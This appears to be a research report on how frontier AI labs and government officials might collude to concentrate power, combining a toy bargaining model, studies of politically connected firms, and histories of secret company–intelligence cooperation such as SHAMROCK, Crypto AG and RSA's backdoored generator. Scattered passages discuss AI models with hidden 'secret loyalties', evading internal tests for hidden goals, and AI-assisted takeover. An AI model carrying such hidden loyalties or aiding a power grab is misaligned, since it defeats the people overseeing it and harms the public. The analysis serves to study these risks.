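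In executive aggrandizement companies follow the ruler, but in other cases they lead. *Seize the state, seize the day*, by Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, used a 1999 survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 former communist countries to study firms that colluded with officials to shape the rules in their own favour. Hellman and Kaufmann's *State Capture in Transition*, a later submission to South Africa's inquiry into state capture, distinguishes administrative corruption, such as bribing an inspector to ignore a law, from state capture, such as paying legislators to write the law in a firm's favour.

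Hellman and Kaufmann argue that post-communist countries were especially vulnerable to capture by firms because they were redistributing property and rewriting their basic rules at the same time. Firms that profited from half-finished reforms then used their influence to stop governments from finishing them. Governments are still writing many of the rules for AI, so a company that gains an early advantage could protect it in the same way. A lab might not need to pay officials for influence, because it already has some if they rely on its models to draft AI rules.

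Hellman and Kaufmann also found that the private party often had more power than the official, and that capture could be legal at the time. The firms still needed a working state to protect their property and enforce the favourable rules. A company whose AI could enforce such rules would have less reason to keep its official partner.

### A bargain no court will enforce

Partners in a seizure of power cannot rely on a court to enforce their agreement, as business partners can. They cannot go to court before they succeed, and afterwards they would control the courts. The economist Daron Acemoglu described the general problem in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain without cost and enforce their agreements will choose whatever makes them best off jointly. Acemoglu argued that this fails in politics because people in power cannot bind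 themselves to keep their promises, and no outsider is strong enough to make them.

*The Political Coase Theorem* tests this idea in a laboratory experiment. Players who had more ways to commit themselves reached better joint outcomes, even when some players had more of these than others. If company insiders and officials were plotting to concentrate power, a better joint outcome for them would be worse for everyone else, so their inability to trust each other protects the public.

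A hypothetical example shows how doubts about success might deter collusion. A president and a chief executive each have a position worth 10. Joint control of the country would be worth 100, split equally, and failure would leave each with −20, for instance through prison and confiscated wealth. At a 40% chance of success, each expects 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 20 = 8, which is less than their current 10, so both decline to collude. At 50%, each expects 15, so both agree.

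Now suppose each partner sees a 50% chance that the other will cut them out after they succeed, leaving them with nothing. Success is then worth 25 on average instead of 50, and the expected value falls to 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 20 = 2.5.

| Chance of success | Chance of being cut out afterwards | Expected value to each | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 8 | Decline |
| 50% | 0% | 15 | Accept |
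| 50% | 50% | 2.5 | Decline |
| 70% | 50% | 11.5 | Accept |

At a 50% chance of success, the partners go ahead only if each puts the chance of betrayal below 20%. The last row is worrying because partners who put the chance of betrayal at 50% would still go ahead if their chance of success were above two-thirds. AI that made a takeover much easier could therefore lead partners to collude even if they distrusted each other a lot.

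The example also leaves out what the betrayer would gain. One partner might be sure to cut out the other and take the full 100, with each equally likely to win. Success would then again be worth 50 to each on average, and both would accept. Distrust would still stop them if they preferred a certain 50 to an even chance of 100, or if their struggle would destroy more than a fifth of the prize. It would also stop a partner who expected to lose.

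### What could hold the partners together

Shared control of the AI might let each partner block the other. As a safeguard against coups, Davidson suggests that one company's system could control a military robot while another company's system could shut it down. Two plotters could use the same arrangement to protect themselves from each other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes hypothetical "treaty bots", AI systems that verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties, possibly for ever. These would provide the enforcer that Acemoglu thought was missing, but the obvious builder is the company, which is one of the parties.

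Each partner could also give the other a hostage, meaning something the other can destroy in response to betrayal. In the example, a partner who takes everything gains 50, so the hostage has to be worth more than that. Evidence of wrongdoing would work well while it could still be taken to prosecutors, but it would lose much of its value once the partners controlled them. Equity has a similar weakness. An official who owns part of a lab would lose money by ruining it, but one who controls the state could take the rest of the shares.

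A third option is to exchange favours gradually. If the partners divided the bargain into ten equal instalments, a partner who cheated on one would gain little and lose all the later ones. This works less well near the end, because if both know which exchange is the last, each has a reason to cheat on it, and therefore on the one before. Some favours, such as command of the armed forces, are also hard to divide into instalments.

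Friendship or shared beliefs might also help the partners trust each other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call any such reason to prefer one leader to another "affinity", and in their model supporters know how much affinity they have with the current leader but not with a challenger. A president and a founder who have been allies for years would need hostages against betrayal less than two strangers would.

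### What could drive them apart

The better a lab is at hiding secret loyalties in its models, the less an official can trust any model it supplies. Davidson thinks a company might have internal tests for hidden goals that its models could not fool, but the official would probably have to take the company's word for the results.

The chief executive has reason to fear the official, who commands the police and the army. A president who no longer wants to share power can have a partner arrested, and the partner's shares in the lab would offer little protection. Early on, the official could seize the lab, but later the lab's systems might run the forces needed to seize it. An official who saw this coming would have a reason to seize the lab early, and an executive who expected that would have a reason to hide how fast the models were improving.

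If they succeed, the partners could become less useful to each other. Once the official has the models and the executive controls the forces, each has already received most of what the other had to offer. Forethought warns that a coup leader could replace even the closest allies with loyal AI.

### Partners who never plan a takeover

Nobody has measured the payoffs in these calculations, and small changes to them can reverse the partners' decision. If failure left each partner with −10 instead of −20, they would accept even at a 40% chance of success. People might also act for reasons the calculations don't include. Forethought lists ideology as a possible motive, along with a belief that not seizing power would lead to something unacceptable, such as a global catastrophe.

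A more serious problem is that the example treats the takeover as a single decision. Forethought thinks that in the most plausible scenarios, people seek only moderate power at first. Suppose each favour between a lab and a ministry gains both sides 1, with a 1% chance of a scandal in which each loses 20. Each favour is worth 0.8 to each side on average, so they keep trading favours, and after thirty there is a 26% chance that at least one has caused a scandal. They may never have considered a coup, but by then the ministry may be unable to work without the lab's models, and the lab may be unable to pay its bills without the ministry.

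Distrust gives little protection when company insiders and officials gradually come to depend on each other through mutually profitable exchanges. Each exchange is small enough to risk, and the partners have no final prize to divide and no obvious moment for betrayal. Their inability to guarantee their promises to each other might break up a conspiracy to seize the state, but it might not stop this growing dependence.

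## What statistical studies show about politically connected firms

Politically connected firms tend to borrow more and hold larger market shares than other firms, and in several countries they win more contracts. The connections may not be the cause, because a capable manager may be good at both winning business and making friends in government. Economists therefore look for events that change a firm's connections but not its abilities, such as a ruler's illness or a close election, and measure what happens to the firm afterwards. Their results give some idea of how much firms and officials gain from the kind of small exchanges that might gradually tie an AI lab to a ministry.

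### A president's health

President Suharto ruled Indonesia for three decades, and his children and friends controlled some of its largest companies. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, Fisman (2001) tried to work out how much of such companies' value depended on him. A Jakarta consultancy had rated the 25 largest business groups from one to five by how much their profits relied on political connections. Fisman compared the share prices of the 79 listed firms in those groups during six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when investors heard that Suharto might be ill.

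Firms more dependent on Suharto did worse in all six episodes of rumours about his health. In July 1996, each step up the five-point scale went with an extra loss of about 0.95 percentage points. The gap was larger when the rumour was more serious, with each further 1% fall in the whole market adding 0.28 points to the loss per step. Investment bankers told Fisman that the market would probably fall 20% if Suharto died suddenly. The fitted equation then gives a loss of 0.19 + 0.28 × 20 ≈ 5.8 points per step, so the most dependent firms would lose about 23 points more than the least dependent. Fisman warned that this figure lies far outside the range of the data. The dependence ratings were also the consultants' opinions.

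Fisman found no link between a firm's dependence on Suharto and how its share price moved when Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997. This suggests that connected firms don't simply react more to bad news of any kind.

Suharto resigned in May 1998 amid riots and a currency collapse, which made it hard to isolate the effect of his departure on share prices. *Does Democratization Promote Competition*, a World Bank working paper, instead found that manufacturers connected to Suharto lost substantial market share after he left. Similarly, after fascism fell in Italy in 1943–1944, new laws barred former fascist politicians from office. Faccio and McConnell (2023) found that firms connected to those politicians later did worse than their peers.

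The owners of such firms therefore had a strong financial reason to keep the ruler in power, though these studies don't show whether they acted on it. Connections can also hurt a firm while the ruler is still in power. *Connections as Liabilities* found that hiring former officials began to hurt Chinese firms during the government's anticorruption campaign, because lenders and investors saw the connection as a bad sign.

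### Connected firms across countries

*Politically connected firms* (Faccio, 2002) searched 19,884 listed companies in 42 countries for large shareholders or top managers who were members of parliament, ministers or close to a leading politician. All the connections it found were legal and appeared in public records. Only 2.7% of the companies had one, but they made up 7.8% of the world's stock market value. Their market shares were on average 6.7 percentage points higher than those of other firms. The difference was 2.5 points for firms connected to a member of parliament and 14.3 points for those in the "close relationship" group, which included friends of top politicians and firms with well-known ties to a ruling party.

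These figures compare different firms at one time, so they can't show that the connection came first. Faccio also looked at 206 cases in which a businessperson entered politics or a politician joined a board. Share prices rose by 0.22% on average, which could easily be chance, but by 1.28% in the more corrupt countries. Half the cases were British, and Faccio found that connections brought firms little in Britain. The published version of the study, *Politically Connected Firms* (2006), covered 47 countries and found a significant rise overall. It also found fewer connections in countries that put more limits on officials' behaviour.

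Connections seem to protect weak firms as well as enrich strong ones. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) followed 450 connected firms in 35 countries and found that governments were more likely to rescue them than similar firms without connections. Among rescued firms, the connected ones performed worse.

### Who wins government contracts

In November 1994, the Republicans won both houses of the US Congress from the Democrats. Companies had mostly chosen their directors before anyone knew the result, so the election changed the value of the directors' connections without changing how capable the companies were. Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013), in *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, found that companies with boards connected to the winning party then received many more government contracts,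 while those connected to the losing party received fewer. This is good evidence that connections affected contracts, although some of the change could reflect the new majority's spending priorities. Goldman and colleagues adjusted for industry to reduce that problem.

Weak scrutiny seems to make connections more valuable. *The Lion's Share* (2022), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found that firms that lobbied received about a third more in US defence contracts than firms that didn't. The difference was mainly among firms with limited ability to do the work efficiently, and where contracts got less scrutiny. Firms may also lobby because they already expect a large contract, so the difference can't all be attributed to lobbying. *Bringing home the bacon* (Wasson and Quinn, 2024) found no link between lobbying and ordinary government contracts for large US companies,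 but did find one for Covid contracts, which officials had to award quickly.

Former officials can also bring in business. *Political Connections and Government Contracting* (2024), an international study, found that hiring former military staff was associated with an increase of about 40% in the value of a firm's defence contracts. The increase was 88% for high-ranking staff and 26% for others.

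The best evidence from a country where elections continued while the checks on its leaders weakened comes from Russia. *Businesspeople in Elected Office* (American Political Science Review, 2018) covered 2,703 firms whose directors ran for regional legislatures between 2004 and 2013. It compared directors who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, because the outcome of a very close race is nearly random. A win raised the firm's revenue by 60% and its profitability by 15% over a term, and the firms gained through access to bureaucrats. The gain was much smaller when many other businesspeople won seats in the same legislature, so the connection was valuable partly because few firms had one. The method applies only to close races, so the effect of winning a safe seat could be different.

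### Police AI in China

These studies all measure what firms gain, but *The Cost of Political Connections* argues that firms can also do favours for politicians. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) measured both sides of an exchange in China, where police buy facial-recognition AI from companies. They combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. They matched the contracts to 7,837 facial-recognition firms, of which 1,095 had worked for the police or another public security agency.

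Police bought more of this AI after local unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

A factory closure might lead to protests and, for separate reasons, to new police equipment. To rule out such explanations, Beraja and colleagues used the weather to predict unrest, then estimated how police purchases responded to the part of it that the weather predicted. When people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm in one city can affect whether people protest there too, but there is no obvious reason it would affect what the police buy months later except through the protest. The response was about 0.35 to 0.38 standard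 deviations, larger than the simple estimate. But the method splits the data at random, and the median across 100 splits was only 0.24. The effect is probably real, but the smaller figure is a safer estimate of its size.

It was harder to measure whether the AI reduced unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had a smaller effect where the police already had more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. AI and cameras together cut it by half or more, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

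The firms gained too. Beraja and colleagues called a police contract politically motivated if it followed a quarter of above-median unrest. In the two years after their first such contract, firms released about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49%, with about half of them for commercial customers. The firms were also more likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that firms without contracts suffered.

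Government data probably explains some of this. One police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system covering at least 30 million people, and most companies could not collect data on nearly that many by themselves. A firm can also use the same data for several products. A related study by three of the same four researchers found that government data obtained through contracts helped firms develop commercial software.

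The researchers checked several other explanations for their results:

| Other explanation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Police were already buying more AI before the unrest | Purchases before and after it | Slightly higher before, much higher in the next quarter |
| Well-run places buy more AI and have less unrest | AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | No clear effect on unrest |
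| Past unrest changes how people respond to the weather | Places with more and less past unrest | No clear difference |
| Better firms win police contracts | Software output before the first contract | No clear difference in level or trend |
| Any government contract in a tense area helps a firm | Police contracts and other agencies' contracts in similar areas | Larger gains from police contracts |

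The last result is less secure than the others. Firms with police contracts released about ten more products than firms with other contracts, but adjusting for the size of the firm and the contract reduced the difference to four, which could have been due to chance. Beraja and colleagues reply that a larger contract may be one way police work helps a firm, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect. They also concede that they did not observe officials' motives directly, and they don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

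This kind of mutual benefit could also make the partners trust each other more. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a ruler who continues to need AI for political control may find it easier to promise not to seize the firms that make it.

The arrangement doesn't clearly count as collusion. The government and the firms each gained from the other, and the arrangement weakened protest, one of the few checks that Chinese citizens have on local officials. But the contracts were in a finance ministry database, and more than a thousand firms had them. Only the firms' access to data looks exclusive. A government and its AI suppliers can apparently strengthen each other through routine purchases, without a secret bargain.

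### From thousands of firms to a few labs

A study can show that connected firms get more contracts without showing why. An official may favour a friend's company because of a bribe, because the official trusts the friend, or because the friend understands what the ministry needs, and the average effect on contracts could be the same in all three cases. Share prices are even harder to interpret. Milyo (2012), in *Stock Market Reactions to Political Events*, accepts that they show how much some firms depend on which party holds power, but argues that people infer too much from them about political influence. An oil company's shares may rise when a party that favours drilling wins, even if nobody on the company's board has political connections.

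Receiving favours is also very different from seizing power. The Russian directors got more revenue and the American companies got more contracts, but nothing in the studies suggests that any of them were trying to take over the government. These methods would also be unlikely to detect an attempt, because one company plotting with a president would barely change an average across thousands of companies.

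Frontier AI companies are hard to study this way because there are so few of them. Suppose there are five labs, two of them have friends in the White House, and those two win the only two large contracts. This would happen one time in ten if officials drew the winners at random, so even a perfect match between connections and contracts would miss the usual one-in-twenty standard for statistical significance. Unlisted labs also have no share price to study, and a favour to a lab inside a large company like Alphabet might barely move the parent's price. Faccio made the related point in the 2002 paper that politicians may prefer to help unlisted firms, where the benefits are easier to hide, so studies of listed companies may miss the largest favours.

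Labs also differ from the typical connected firm. In *Differences between Politically Connected and Nonconnected Firms*, Faccio (2010) found that connected firms had weaker accounting results than others, so one can often reasonably suspect that they didn't win contracts on merit. A frontier lab may have both powerful friends and the best model, in which case winning a contract would be weak evidence that its connections helped. It may also be much harder to replace than one of several thousand facial-recognition firms, which would let it ask for more in return for its cooperation. But frontier models learn largely from public text, so police data might help a lab less than it helped those firms.

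The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to AI companies, but some of the conditions that made connections valuable might. Connections seemed to matter more in the United States when contracts got less scrutiny, and in Russia when fewer rivals had connections. A classified deal with one lab would meet both conditions. None of these studies covers the labs' dealings with Washington in 2025 and 2026. Because there are so few labs, comparing individual decisions would be more useful than comparing averages. For example, if two labs applied for the same permit with similar evidence and only the one with friends in government got it, investigators could ask about that decision.

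## Secret cooperation between companies and intelligence agencies since 1945

Some cases are documented well enough to show who asked a company for help, who agreed, and what officials offered in return. The fullest records concern communications companies that secretly helped intelligence agencies, mostly American ones. Since 1945, agencies have asked such companies for telegrams, call records and weakened encryption, and usually only a few people in each company knew. Inquiries, lawsuits and leaks later made some of the internal documents public.

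### Thirty years of telegrams

During the Second World War, US military censors could read every international telegram. The Army wanted to keep receiving foreign governments' messages in peacetime, so in August 1945 it sent two representatives to the telegraph companies in New York. The account in the Senate Church Committee's 1976 report, *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, is based on their letters.

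An official at ITT refused outright, but a vice president at Western Union agreed, unless the attorney general ruled the practice illegal. The Army's representatives returned to ITT and suggested that it wouldn't want to be the only company holding out. ITT's president agreed the same day, provided that the attorney general didn't find the practice illegal. RCA's president was also willing to cooperate once he had heard from the attorney general.

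The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The Communications Act of 1934 barred telegraph companies from disclosing messages, and the executives also feared that the telegraph workers' union would find out and report them. The executives were apparently willing to ignore the lawyers if the attorney general promised to protect them. The Church Committee found no document showing that he did, but the copying began within weeks. The programme later got the codename SHAMROCK.

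In December 1947, Defense Secretary James Forrestal, speaking for the president, told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next year he tried to get Congress to make the arrangement legal. A Senate committee approved a bill in closed session, but Forrestal's representative did not want a debate on the Senate floor, and the bill apparently went no further. The companies received another assurance in 1949, and nobody the Church Committee interviewed knew of any later one.

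So few people knew about SHAMROCK that eventually hardly anyone could explain it. According to a 1946 Army letter, only two or three people in each company knew. Later managers assumed that the arrangement was valid and continued it. In 1968, a vice president at Western Union International found a microfilm machine in the transmission room, and the courier who collected the film told the company that he didn't know the basis for the arrangement. The National Security Agency (NSA) had run the programme since 1952, and Louis Tordella, its deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president since Truman had known of it.

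New technology made the companies' help much more valuable. At first, staff sorted paper tapes by hand to find foreign messages. In the 1960s RCA and ITT switched to magnetic tape, which the NSA could search electronically for names on its "watch list", including those of Americans active in the civil rights and antiwar movements. By SHAMROCK's last years, analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. According to the statement the Church Committee (1975) read into the public record, the companies had understood that the government would pick out only foreign targets' messages, but they never asked whether this was still true.

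The investigators found SHAMROCK by luck. The CIA had compiled a list of its own possible abuses, and one entry mentioned an office in New York that it had provided to the NSA for copying telegrams. Snider recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, his memoir of the inquiry, that the NSA put off his questions for months and explained SHAMROCK only after a leak to The New York Times. By then the defense secretary had ended the programme. President Ford phoned senators to ask them not to publish, but the committee named the companies anyway. The Army's letters from 1945 turned up the following March, after the investigation had closed.

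The companies and the NSA both said the companies had received no money or favours and had acted out of patriotism. Tordella told Snider that the companies had trusted the government's word that national security was at stake. Snider recommended keeping their names secret because he thought exposure would bring lawsuits and discourage other companies from helping. The committee's chief counsel replied that the companies had a duty to protect their customers' privacy.

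SHAMROCK was concealed, and it weakened a check on surveillance because the NSA never got a warrant. It is harder to identify what the companies got in return. Nobody has found a payment, so patriotism is a plausible motive, but the executives clearly also knew that they were taking a legal risk. A promise not to prosecute only protected the companies from a risk that the government's own request had created.

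### The company that the CIA bought

From the start, money was part of intelligence agencies' secret cooperation with Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) is based on leaked internal histories of the operation by the CIA and the BND, the West German intelligence service.

In 1951, over dinner at a Washington club, the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed with the American codebreaker William Friedman to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. In return, the Americans would pay him up to $700,000 in advance for lost sales. They could also make a veiled threat to flood the market with surplus machines from the war. US officials argued among themselves for years before keeping their side of the deal, but Hagelin kept his from the beginning. He felt loyal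 to the United States, and Friedman was an old friend. These ties probably mattered a lot, because no court could have enforced the deal.

The favours grew over time. In 1960, the CIA paid Hagelin $855,000 to renew the agreement, plus $70,000 a year, and gave the company marketing money so that it would win contracts over its rivals. By 1967, Crypto was selling a machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed. Its output looked random but repeated often enough for the NSA to break the encryption. In 1970, the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind shell companies in Liechtenstein. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines.

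Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement. The engineers were harder to deceive, because they could see flaws in the designs that their managers kept stopping them from fixing. In 1977, the chief executive fired an engineer, Peter Frutiger, who had apparently repaired machines in Syria without permission. After the repairs, the NSA could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages. When the company hired another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, the next year, NSA officials worried that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She later designed a very strong algorithm, which went into 50 machines before executives noticed. They sold those machines to banks. The agencies eventually recruited a respected mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, whom none of the engineers felt able to challenge.

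The BND decided that the risk was too great and sold its share, but its exit did not expose the secret. Crypto Museum dates the CIA's sole ownership from June 1994. The CIA continued the operation until 2018. According to GPDel's Swiss parliamentary inquiry, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the secret came out in 2020 through a copy of the CIA's history that the Germans had received around 2005. GPDel had no doubt that the history was authentic, though it found mistakes in the details about Switzerland.

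GPDel's oversight also failed. After Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992, Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without establishing who owned it. Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign intelligence services owned it, but told neither its minister nor GPDel, which was following the police investigation at the time. Swiss foreign intelligence later secured its access to the company's technical secrets with American consent and used them to read other countries' messages. The defence minister in office in 2019 was the first to learn of this.

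Those involved mostly defend the operation. Bobby Ray Inman, a former NSA director, told Miller he had no qualms about it because it provided valuable intelligence on large parts of the world. Swissinfo reported that Philippe Bauer, a member of GPDel, said the information Switzerland gained had served the country. GPDel concluded that Swiss law allowed the two services to jointly use a Swiss company to spy abroad, but that ministers should have known about it.

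Crypto's first two decades come close to the definition of collusion. Hagelin got money and help against competitors, and the agencies got secret influence over what he sold. After 1970, Crypto was no longer an independent company that the agencies had to bargain with. But the arrangement mainly harmed foreign governments and Crypto's own deceived staff. The histories contain no sign that Hagelin or the agencies used it to escape control at home so that they could govern.

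### After September 2001

On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect some communications and call records without the court orders that a 1978 surveillance law normally required. The agency needed help from the telephone companies whose equipment carried the traffic. The *NSA IG Report*, a leaked 2009 working draft by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, describes how the NSA recruited the companies but identifies them only by letters.

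Companies A and B had asked the NSA how they could help before Bush signed the authorization. Company B offered call records, and the NSA, which had no authority to take them, suggested trying the FBI. On 8 October, the NSA told its staff to approach companies A, B and C, and all three agreed within days. Together they gave the NSA access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the United States. Each company agreed without official knowledge that the others had joined, so the NSA apparently didn't use the argument that had worked on ITT in 1945, that another company had already agreed.

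The NSA told the companies in letters that the president had authorised their help and that the attorney general had agreed it was legal. Alberto Gonzales, then Bush's White House counsel, later said it was important for the companies' staff to know that the attorney general had approved. But the NSA was not allowed to read the Justice Department's original legal opinion. When its general counsel asked for it, the vice president's lawyer refused and read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone. The companies' outside lawyers could learn of the programme only with White House approval.

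According to the inspector general's draft, the NSA told companies that participation was voluntary, and some refused. Company E's chief executive agreed in February 2002 to supply call records for security at the Salt Lake City Winter Olympics, but its general counsel eventually decided against it. Company F asked for a letter from the attorney general certifying that the programme was legal. Its chief executive agreed to help, but the NSA's general counsel said the company never did. These cases suggest that a company's lawyers can be a check on secret cooperation if executives tell them about it and follow their advice.

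Money seems to have mattered less to the companies than legal cover. The NSA spent about $146 million on the programme over five fiscal years, and only part of that went to partnerships with companies. The companies could perhaps have asked for much more, because General Keith Alexander, who became NSA director in 2005, thought losing companies A and B would do irrevocable damage to US signals intelligence.

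The New York Times revealed the warrantless programme in December 2005. The following month, Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, went to the San Francisco office of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026) recounts that Klein had run the room on the seventh floor of an AT&T building where the company's fibre-optic network met the wider internet. A splitter copied the signal, and cables carried the copy one floor down to Room 641A, which only staff with NSA clearance could enter. Government Executive's *Telecom giant pulled into domestic eavesdropping controversy* (2006) adds that the split cables included AT&T's links to other networks, so the room could receive messages from people who had never been AT&T customers.

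EFF used Klein's evidence in *Hepting v. AT&T*, a lawsuit on behalf of the company's customers. J. Scott Marcus, a former adviser to the US communications regulator, testified as an expert that the equipment was well suited to capturing and analysing large volumes of data, according to EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility*. Klein knew how the cables ran but couldn't see what happened behind the door, so he provided strong evidence of what the NSA could collect but little evidence of what it kept. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it would reveal state secrets. The judge refused in July 2006, and the government and AT&T appealed.

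### What refusal cost Qwest

In May 2006, USA Today reported that AT&T had given the NSA access to a huge number of call records (Wolfson, *The NSA, AT&T, and the Secrets of Room 641A*). The newspaper also reported that Qwest had refused to do so. Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, confirmed through his lawyer that officials had asked for customers' records in autumn 2001. The lawyer said Nacchio had refused because the officials had no warrant or other legal authority. USA Today's sources said the NSA had hinted that Qwest might lose classified contracts if it refused.

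Nacchio claimed the threat was real. In 2007, a jury convicted him of insider trading for selling shares when he knew Qwest was likely to miss its revenue targets. He argued that he had expected large secret contracts, and that the NSA withheld them after he turned down a different request in February 2001, months before the attacks of 11 September. The judge kept most of the classified material out of the trial, and an appeals court upheld the convictions. No court decided whether the NSA had retaliated.

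There are good reasons to be cautious about Nacchio's story. He needed an innocent explanation for his share sales, and Qwest could have lost contracts for ordinary commercial reasons. The inspector general's Company E may also be Qwest, which was the main local telephone company in Utah. If it is, Nacchio was the chief executive who agreed to help in February 2002, and the general counsel blocked the cooperation. Still, other executives may have believed Nacchio's story, and a company that thinks refusal is dangerous will behave much the same whether or not it is.

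### Immunity after the fact

By 2008, telephone companies faced about 40 lawsuits over the warrantless surveillance programme. The 1978 law let each person monitored illegally claim at least $1,000, so a company that had exposed ten million customers might have owed $10 billion. Congress responded with the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on 10 July 2008.

Under the act, a judge had to dismiss a lawsuit against a company if the attorney general certified that any of several grounds applied. One was that the company had helped with a counterterrorism programme that the president authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, and had received a written request, such as the letters of 2001, describing the programme as authorised and lawful. Another was that the company had not helped at all. The judge could reject the certificate only if substantial evidence did not support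 it, and could not reveal publicly which ground applied, so customers would not learn whether their company had taken part. The judge didn't have to decide whether the programme had been legal, only whether officials had told the company that it was.

Supporters, including most of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that the companies had relied in good faith on written assurances during an emergency, and that other companies would refuse to help in future if the lawsuits bankrupted these ones. Opponents such as Senator Russ Feingold replied that the lawsuits were one of the few ways to get a court to rule on the programme. The act still let people sue the government, and it required the agencies' inspectors general, including the NSA's, to review the programme. The *Hepting* judge dismissed the cases against the companies in 2009, an appeals court upheld the dismissals in 2011, and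 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

The telegraph executives had wanted this kind of protection in 1945 but got only promises that might expire with the administration. Congress debated the 2008 law openly, and it covered every company that met the conditions, so it was not a secret favour. But it rewarded only companies that had cooperated, which affects what the next company will expect. Suppose a company sees a 50% chance that its secret help will come out and cost it $10 billion, an expected loss of $5 billion. If it also thinks there is an 80% chance that Congress would forgive it, the expected loss falls to $1 billion, and a modest contract or a little pressure might be enough to persuade it to help.

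### Orders, subscriptions and a weakened product

Three more arrangements came to light in 2013, and they differ a lot in how much choice the company had. The first, PRISM, was the NSA's system for obtaining emails, chats and files from Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, Apple and other internet companies. Leaked slides dated Microsoft's entry to September 2007 and Apple's to October 2012. The companies were mostly obeying legal orders. Yahoo challenged one in the secret surveillance court, lost in 2008, and complied after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers, and the director of national intelligence said PRISM was a lawful way of collecting foreigners' communications under court supervision. PRISM is much closer to compulsion than to collusion because it involved a statute, a court and briefings to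 Congress, even though the public didn't know about it.

Under the Hemisphere program, the government paid AT&T from 2007 to station employees with drug investigators. The employees searched call records going back to 1987. Investigators needed only a subpoena from their own agency, which did not require a judge's approval. They were instructed in training slides never to mention Hemisphere in official documents, so a defendant might never learn where the evidence had come from. The Justice Department called subpoenas for drug dealers' phone records a routine tactic and pointed out that AT&T, not the government, stored the data. Hemisphere mainly served police work, but the secrecy made it harder for courts to examine the program.

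RSA, a security company, sold software that other companies used to encrypt data. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a secret contract to make a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG the default in that software. Encryption depends on random numbers that nobody else can predict. The generator used two fixed points on a curve, P and Q. It used a secret number s to calculate its output from sQ and its next secret number from sP. Anyone who knew a number d for which P = dQ could multiply the output point by d to get d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and then predict all the generator's later outputs. Working out d from P and Q is practically impossible, but whoever chose the two points could have chosen d first and used it to calculate P.

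Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007 without accusing anyone. RSA kept the generator as the default until September 2013, when news reports based on leaked NSA documents suggested that the flaw was deliberate. RSA said it had never made a contract intending to weaken its products, and that it had trusted the NSA's advice when it chose the generator in 2004. Reuters' sources said that business leaders, not technical staff, had handled the deal, so both accounts could be partly true. If the flaw was deliberate, the generator resembled an AI model with a secret loyalty, because an inspection could show that the weakness was possible but not that anyone held the key.

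### How the secrets lasted

| Case | Who in the company knew | What officials wanted | What they offered | Could the company refuse? | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | Top executives and lawyers, later a few managers | Copies of telegrams | Promises of no prosecution, appeals to patriotism | Yes, and ITT did at first | 30 years | A CIA list of its own abuses, then a Senate inquiry |
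| Crypto AG | The founder, later one director and a few others | Limits on sales, then rigged machines | Money and help against rivals | Probably, until the sale in 1970 | 69 years, with public suspicion from 1992 | A leaked CIA history |
| Warrantless programme and Room 641A | Cleared executives, some lawyers and technicians | Call records and access to traffic | Letters vouching for legality, some funding, immunity later | Officially yes, and some did | 4 years | The press, then an AT&T technician |
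| Qwest | The chief executive and lawyers | Call records | Secret contracts, if Nacchio is right | Yes, at a disputed cost | 5 years | The press and Nacchio's lawyer |
| PRISM | Mainly legal and compliance staff | Messages of foreign targets | Costs and legal protection | Only by going to court, where Yahoo lost | 6 years | An NSA contractor's leak |
| Hemisphere | Staff working with investigators, others unknown | Searches of call records | Payment | Probably | 6 years | An activist's public records request |
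| RSA | Reportedly business executives | A weak generator as the default | Reportedly $10 million | Yes | 9 years | The same contractor's leak, then Reuters |

Secret cooperation can last for decades when few people know about it. None of these arrangements came to light because a director, shareholder or auditor objected. Technical staff were the most likely to notice, but this often changed little. Frutiger lost his job, and Crypto's other engineers mostly stopped asking questions after the chief executive told some of them that the company was not entirely free to do what it wanted. Klein spoke up only after he had retired and newspapers had broken the story. A lab that used AI for most of its engineering would have fewer employees able to notice and expose such cooperation.

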